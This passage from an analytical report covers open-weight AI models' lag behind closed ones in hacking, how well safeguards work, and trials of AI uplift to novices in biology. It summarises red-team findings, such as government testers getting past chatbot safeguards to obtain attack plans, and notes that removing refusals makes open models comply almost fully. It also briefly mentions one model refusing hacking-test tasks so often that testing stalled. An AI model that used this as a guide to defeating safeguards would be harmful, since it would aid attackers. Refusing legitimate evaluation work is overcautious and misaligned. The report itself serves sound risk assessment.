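Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Martin reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already done so. The pattern seen with GLM-5.2 therefore recurred at a higher level of ability. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about five months, and only the newest closed models could do the hardest tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

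The table collects the estimates. Each score gap uses the scale of its own test, so the gaps cannot be compared with one another.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag | Score gap to the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Best on each day, 2023–2025 | 3 months | About 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best on each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) | 8 points (7 to 11) |
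| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Not stated |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 | 31 points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Not stated |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Not stated |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | 36 points on ExploitBench |
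| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | ExploitBench | Kimi K3 | Not stated | 44 points |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 11 points |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | Hardest range still unsolved |

### Why the estimates differ

The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. When a test is too easy, every model scores near the top and the gap disappears. On one set of school mathematics problems that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 got 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, scores too close to the maximum to show which model is better at mathematics. Less familiar tasks tend to show larger gaps. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. It also gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight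 models struggled even when the task was well defined.

Contamination can also make the gap look smaller than it is. A test is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memory. Developers can cause a milder form of the problem by adjusting a model repeatedly until it does well on popular public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed models do, and warns that its index may therefore understate the lag.

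CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this warning. On a well-known public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 81.0%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models translate programs from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. Scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ, but converting them to odds allows for this. GPT-5.5's odds were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. The two tests also call for different skills, so contamination may not fully explain the wider gap on the private test. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on that test than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

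Weak elicitation has the opposite effect and can make open-weight models look less capable than they are. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, for instance by improving its instructions or tools. AISI made no special effort to do this with the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used instructions supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without them. A criminal group with one target and plenty of time might get more out of a model than an institute that has to test many models in the same way.

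All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model was released. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that developers may have stronger models they haven't released. The full lag is therefore the measured lag plus any months a closed model existed before its release.

An open-weight model's release date can be ambiguous too. Using the date Kimi K3 was announced instead of the date its weights were published would cut Raschka's 95 days to 84. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the two dates fall in October and November. The date the weights were published is better for studying misuse, because until then Moonshot could monitor users and cut them off.

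Contamination and unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one, while weak elicitation makes it shorter, and these errors do not cancel out neatly. The ranges are probably the most relevant test for a group that wants to carry out a real attack, since they require a model to complete a long task on an unfamiliar network. They give lags of about five to seven months. The 64 days in Raschka's count are better read as a lower limit.

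### Did safeguards on closed models hold Kimi K3 back?

Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular general tests but was far behind them at hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, could explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced hacking help, so a developer that copied Claude through its public service would collect many examples of its general knowledge and programming but few of its hacking. AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, so they measured hacking ability that an outsider could hardly have copied.

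If this idea is right, a safeguard on a closed model turns away malicious customers and also lengthens open-weight models' lag in the abilities it blocks.

The evidence for this hypothesis is circumstantial. Kratsios's accusation does not show what was in Moonshot's training data, and two other results fit the hypothesis poorly. First, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Kimi K3 was also far behind in mathematics. Developers have no reason to block mathematics, so missing outputs cannot explain that weakness. Second, GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability on CAISI's scales. If blocked outputs were a serious obstacle for developers who rely on distillation, hacking should have been GLM-5.2's weak point, unless its developer, Z.ai, relied on distillation much less than Moonshot did.

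A more mundane explanation fits the results in both hacking and mathematics. Kimi K3 may have done well on popular tests partly because its developer prepared it for them, and may have done less well on long, difficult problems of any kind. The closed models' jump in April would then have made the gap in hacking look especially large.

Kimi K3.1 Pro rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that blocking outputs keeps followers from learning to hack. About three months after Kimi K3, Moonshot had a model level with Mythos 5. Moonshot could have trained it directly on hacking exercises, where a computer can check whether an attack worked and no stronger model has to supply the answers, or it could have obtained outputs that the safeguards should have stopped. The model may also have become better at hacking because it became better at programming and at long tasks. AISI's results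 do not distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them, the safeguards did not keep Moonshot from reaching the capability for long.

The safeguards may still have delayed Moonshot by a few months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score matched a closed model from September, while its hacking score matched one from June. A delay of about three months would fit that difference. But Raschka counts only publicly available closed models. This excludes Anthropic's Mythos 5, which has restricted access and may already have been ahead of the public models in June. Epoch AI's figures also give little support for a delay. They show a general lag of four months and a hacking lag of six to seven, but the general lag rises to six under the stricter rule, which removes most of the difference. Only a reliable account of Moonshot's training data would settle the question.

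### Is there a comparable figure for biology?

None of these studies measures a lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but checked only whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI's science exams include biology alongside physics and chemistry. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, both close to the maximum.

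The closest thing to an estimate of the lag in biology comes from the safety nonprofit SaferAI. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites a TechCrunch report, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. This is too vague to compare with the hacking estimates because it gives no range and combines the two fields. A comparable estimate would require a fixed set of biology tasks with scores for closed models from many different months, as AISI has for hacking.

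Applying the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking to biology is therefore a guess. The near tie on science exams could mean that the lag is shorter in biology, or only that the exams are too easy to show the gap. There may be no lag for specialised biological tools that a university publishes immediately.

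## What stops a malign group from using a capable model?

A group with access to a capable model may still fail to get what it wants from it. The obstacles include developers' safeguards and practical problems such as the cost of hardware.

During training, the developer rewards the model for refusing dangerous requests, which builds this safeguard into the model's weights. Other safeguards run on the developer's machines, so they do not apply to an open-weight model that someone runs privately. These include classifiers (separate programs that block requests and answers on dangerous subjects), account bans and, for the strongest systems, checks on users.

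### How the layers on a closed model work together

Several imperfect safeguards can be much stronger than one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous request gets past the model's trained refusals one time in five and past a classifier one time in ten. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 50 succeeds. A user who can try 50 times then has a 64% chance of at least one success, but a user who loses the account after five tries has only about a 10% chance. Account bans help mainly by limiting retries, and they work only if the developer can keep the same person from coming back. Real safeguards are also less independent than this, because whatever gets a request past one may also get it past the next.

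Vetted access goes further by shutting out anonymous users. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it expected other models to acquire the same hacking skills. Vetting depends on the quality of the checks and on approved users keeping their accounts secure. It also protects the public only until an equivalent model becomes available without vetting.

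### The GAO tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, reports that each model gave investigators feasible plans for an attack in under 12 hours. Two produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and two for an attack on the electricity grid.

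In every test the platform's safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators always got past them with common techniques. The investigators used their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to judge whether the plans would work. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), those experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad. GAO assigned the platforms to the two scenarios at random, ran the experiment once on each, and did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

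This is good evidence that the safeguards of April 2026 could not be relied on to stop a persistent user. Their failure rate is uncertain, since four failures in four attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as about 40%. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

GAO accepts that the information was not new, but says the platforms saved time by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. To measure this uplift, the investigators would have needed a second team doing the same work without AI. They could also ask a bomb squad commander whether the plans would work. Few attackers can do this, so a novice might not discover that a convincing plan was wrong.

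Closed models differ widely in how well they resist attacks on their safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that two of four leading models withstood every attack its testers ran in July, while the testers broke the other two at low cost. A group that one developer turns away can try another, so the protection closed models give the public depends heavily on the least resistant model that can do what the group wants.

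### The Tech Against Terrorism tests

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make, and reported the results in October 2026. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100.

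Under this strict standard, a model that wrongly answered only 1% of mass-casualty requests would have a 63% chance of failing a test that contained 100 of them. The strictness makes sense because one complete answer might be all an attacker needs, but it makes the share of models that failed a poor measure of how often they help. News outlets also disagree about which models the figure covers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* applies it only to models whose safeguards someone had removed. CBS News applies it to all the models and is probably right, since Tech Against Terrorism shared the research with CBS, and Anadolu Ajansı was relying on CBS's report.

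*Guardrails Under Test*, a paper by the organisation's director on an earlier pilot, gives the rates that the October figure leaves out. The pilot covered nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each test was a single question with no follow-up and no attempt to defeat the safeguards. To judge uplift, the testers ran equivalent web searches and graded the difference between the model's answer and what a competent person could have found in a similar time. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, they also had to consider whether the answer was accurate.

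The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what a search would find. Two of the 27 models had already had their safety training removed, but if every model answered the same number of questions, those two could account for at most 7 percentage points of that third.

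The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The director suspects that developers had prepared for the questions they expected. US agreements for testing models before release cover hacking, biology and chemical weapons, but nobody seems to be planning similar tests for terrorism as such. Compliance also varied with wording, from 17% to 42% for requests with the same technical content.

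Whether a model had open weights did not determine how well it refused. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The director regards the pilot's figures as lower limits because a real user can ask again. That is fair for the compliance rate, but nobody tried to act on the answers, so the pilot does not show how much they would have helped someone.

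### What remains when the weights are public

People can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and share the altered copy, so other users don't need the skill to do it themselves. The two altered models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. In the October tests, according to Anadolu Ajansı, one small Meta model scored 97 out of 100 with its refusals and about 3 without them. The alteration can make a model less capable, particularly a very large one. Outsiders do not yet know how well it works on the newest releases.

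CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact, and the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. Publicly known methods of defeating refusals had little effect on how often it refused, and often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that required building a working attack from a known software flaw. Defenders do the same work to find out which flaws are serious, so a model trained to refuse it will also turn away legitimate users.

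GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the study. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any screening Z.ai applies to its online service, but tested the American models with their screening in place. This is the right way to compare a downloaded model with a closed one, though it would be an unfair comparison of the companies' services.

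The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI set, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to build attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### Filtering the training data

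A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This protection still works when a group has the model's weights, because it doesn't depend on refusals that the group could remove.

The best-known evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with material related to biological threats filtered out. The models trained on filtered data showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

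Filtering therefore removes knowledge but leaves the model able to reason about a document it is given. That should hinder a group with a trained biologist and a library much less than a novice who does not know what to look for. The models were also small, so the experiment cannot rule out that a frontier model, which knows far more general science, could work out some of what the filter removed.

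Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced it had reduced the model's hacking ability when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives Moonshot's explanation that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it was trained further. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in the later stage where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general programming tasks.

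Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering on an internal test in which the model had to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but Maier notes that the released model remained substantially better at this than Kimi K3. AISI later found the released model about level with Mythos 5, so the filtering did not keep strong hacking ability from the public.

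The filtering seems to have weakened ordinary programming ability only slightly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of realistic computer tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). These are Moonshot's own figures, and the public scores do not isolate the effect of the filtering, which would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

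Two differences may explain why filtering worked better in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training the existing Kimi K3 further, so the model kept whatever it had already learned. *Deep Ignorance* also targeted dangerous biology, some of which consists of specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents. Hacking ability is harder to remove because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one, so removing much of it would also make the model worse at programming.

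Moonshot says it does not want open-weight models to push the limits of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its policy is to stay behind the frontier, with no fixed level of ability at which it would refuse to publish a model.

### Holding back the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but withheld the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed stronger protection first. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai said it now screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has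 trained it to reject malicious tasks.

Z.ai released the weights on August 28, two weeks after announcing the model. Moonshot took 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights, so safety precautions added little to the time a Chinese developer might have taken anyway. Two weeks is enough to patch a few urgent flaws, but far too short to change how hospitals or small firms protect themselves. Of the protections Z.ai listed, only the training to refuse malicious tasks remains in a downloaded copy.

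That training does not seem to have been strong. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and GAO had got past Claude's safeguards in the spring. Still, CAISI's and SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 make the finding about GLM-5.3 believable.

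Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model in stages, each depending on evidence that the risks are manageable. The delay before full release would then depend on the danger instead of a launch schedule. Developers would need common standards, because one company can now freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Licence terms can't replace staged release, because users can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it, and terrorists are even less likely to comply.

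### Hardware and rented computing

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about a day and a half, but a top consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold only about a fiftieth of them. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for running the smaller GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, or about seven such cards.

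Enthusiasts keep finding ways to run large models on less memory. Willison relays a user's report of running Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. The method reads parts of the model from the laptop's disk as they are needed, which saves memory but makes the model slower. At an assumed 10 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes less than two minutes, but the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attack on a simulated network would take nearly four months. Weak hardware therefore hardly limits a lone attacker who wants advice, but it does limit one who wants an AI agent to do the work.

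A group can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Renting the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $4,600 a day, assuming $3 an hour for each processor. An extortion gang could afford that, but most lone attackers could not. Paying a company that already hosts the model is much cheaper, at tens of dollars for a long hacking run. In both cases the group depends on a business that has its payment details and can cut it off.

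Hosting companies therefore have some of the control that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) argues for action where companies distribute and evaluate open models, not for a ban on them. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that a host in a permissive country could still offer a frontier model without refusals to anyone who opens an account. Lone attackers could then use a model that is too large for them to run themselves.

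Small models will also improve. Epoch AI estimates that models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag the best models by about a year. If the same lag held for hacking, an attacker could run a model like Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at home by about April 2027. But the estimate is based on general test scores, and small models could take longer to become capable of long attacks on unfamiliar networks.

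### Skill, and which barriers stop whom

Getting good work from a model takes some skill. The user has to break a project into questions, notice when an answer is wrong and know what to do when the model gets stuck. Even the doctors in the medical trial left out sound advice the model gave them. GAO says the time needed to produce an attack plan can vary with the user's experience. Better models reduce the skill needed by asking for missing details and checking their own work, but they can check only what they can observe. A model can read the error message when a program fails, but when it advises on physical work it relies on the user to describe what went wrong.

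The table gives a judgement of how well each barrier works against a lone novice and against an organised group with money and some technical staff.

| Barrier | Lone novice | Organised group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Deter casual attempts, but often fail against persistence | Weak |
| Classifiers, monitoring and account bans | Strong on the best-protected closed models | Moderate: they cost time and risk exposure, and may drive the group to open models |
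| Vetted access | Very strong | Strong, unless the group steals the model or recruits an approved user |
| Filtered training data | Strong for specialised facts, weak for hacking | Weak if the group has its own experts and documents |
| Delayed release of weights | Works while it lasts | Works while it lasts |
| Hardware | Strong against running the largest models at home, weak against hosted or small ones | Weak: mainly an expense |
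| Skill in using the model | Often decisive for long projects | Moderate: the group can recruit or train people |

Evidence from one insurgent group supports the low ratings in the right-hand column, at least for everyday uses. Former Boko Haram members interviewed by Juelich (2026) for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* said the group began using AI years ago. Safeguards designed to block help with a biological weapon were unlikely to prevent that, because much of an armed group's daily work looks like anyone else's.

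The novice's position could change more. Nearly all the barriers that work well against novices today depend on a company controlling the model. Once a model that runs on a home computer is good enough for a dangerous task, those barriers no longer apply, and the novice is limited only by his own skill and his access to the materials the task requires.

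## How much does AI help a novice in biology?

Researchers have tested how much AI helps with biology in four settings, each closer to a real laboratory than the last: written questions, planning exercises, computer tasks, and supervised laboratory work with harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. AI does very well on written questions and helps novices a great deal with computer tasks. Planning exercises have given mixed results. In the largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

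### Written questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of questions about fixing problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess on a question with five statements would be right one time in 32. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model, OpenAI's o3, answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. The model outscored 94% of the experts.

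Tests like this have since become less useful for tracking progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that experts think are relevant to real-world risk.

Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria (95% intervals of roughly 33% to 49%). They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint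 to give. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises the concern that tests built on charts from published papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work.

No novice used the models in these tests, so they do not measure uplift.

### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. In an early classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students worrying information within an hour, but the exercise had no comparison group.

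Two studies from early 2024 tested whether a language model helps. RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant improvement from GPT-4. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The models RAND tested dated from summer 2023, and a study of 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect.

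Anthropic's 2025 trial had a different result. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people with Claude did notably better, which helped persuade Anthropic to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) names the consultancy Deloitte as the grader and lists no comparable trial by the six other developers it covers.

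With groups that small, one or two unusually good planners can move the average. Vaccaro and colleagues count Anthropic's studies among those with too few participants. But a company deciding whether to release a model may reasonably act on weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Companies still use planning trials in their testing, and Anthropic ran two more uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

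Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger exercise for Amazon to test one of its models before release. They recruited 527 non-experts and divided them among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, with about 140 people each on the chemical and biological ones. Most had taken at least one college course in the relevant science but had no degree in it. Some planned with a search engine, some with the model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The experts who graded the plans did not know which had involved AI.

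Amazon's model gave no "material uplift" in biology or chemistry. It did in the radiological scenario, so Amazon changed the model and retested it until it fell below the threshold. But the standard for material uplift was strict. An improvement had to be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against strict corrections in safety research, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The result is good evidence against a large effect of that model on written plans, but weaker evidence against a modest one.

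### Computer tasks

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer, such as analysing genetic sequences or writing code to design an experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of questions and tasks of this kind, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks, each either with or without AI.

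AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the comparison favors the novices because they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question.

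The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, as in the earlier trial with doctors. Novices were also overconfident, which could lead an attacker to act on wrong answers. When novices said they were completely certain, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%.

Participants did no better with AI on one set of virology tasks, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. This was probably because the organisers had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on. If so, AI may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding and explaining the right information. But an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result, so it isn't conclusive evidence of this. The overall estimate is more reliable, though it depends heavily on the ten people who answered the written questions.

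### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effects on biology, ran the trial. It recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

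Participants worked by themselves in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless material to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They had safety training but no teacher or written procedures, and had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

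The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 forecasters, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. The forecasters' median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

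AI seemed to help with parts of the work. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

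### How AI can help with steps but not with the whole

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a project has ten steps, and AI raises the chance of passing each of the first eight from 80% to 90%. It does nothing for the last two, which people pass 30% of the time. In a group of 77, the expected numbers are

without AI: 77 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 13 reach step nine, and 13 × 0.3² ≈ 1 finishes

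with AI: 77 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 33 reach step nine, and 33 × 0.3² ≈ 3 finish

A trial would easily detect the difference between 13 and 33, but it could not distinguish one finisher from three, even though AI has more than doubled each person's chance of finishing.

The real trial had this problem. Its organisers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, which would have nearly doubled the number of finishers, to about 12% of AI users. It had a 73% chance if AI tripled the odds, which would have meant about 17% finishing.

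Vaccaro and colleagues recommend asking whether a study can rule out an effect large enough to matter, such as a fivefold improvement, instead of reporting only that it found no significant difference. Active Site's trial rules out a fivefold improvement for the novices and models it tested, because the upper end of its interval is a 2.62-fold improvement. Active Site similarly concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

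Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but there may be no benefit.

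| Setting | Study | People | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | None using AI | Virologists | 43.8% for the leading model, 22.1% for virologists |
| Planning | RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Planning | OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Internet | Mild improvement at most, not significant |
| Planning | Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet | Notable improvement |
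| Planning | Gupta and colleagues | 527, in four fields | Search engine | No material uplift in biology or chemistry |
| Computer tasks | Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Internet | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet | Completion of core tasks 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Would newer models do better?

Some of the novices failed because AI gave them bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task. The task began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 AI users chose correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

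But many of the 56 had ordered several options, including wrong ones. Based on what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had chosen options that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice the rate based on all 56.

If all 60 people who got as far as ordering materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right choice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how current models perform on this task.

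In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. One reason for the delay is the effort involved. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year.

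After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of AI users to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those increases are small, but Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Can coaching replace hands-on skill?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which implies that good advice will not be enough. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by biosecurity researchers at SecureBio, is the most detailed case against relying on that barrier. They object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks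 to months by their estimate, and only learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years.

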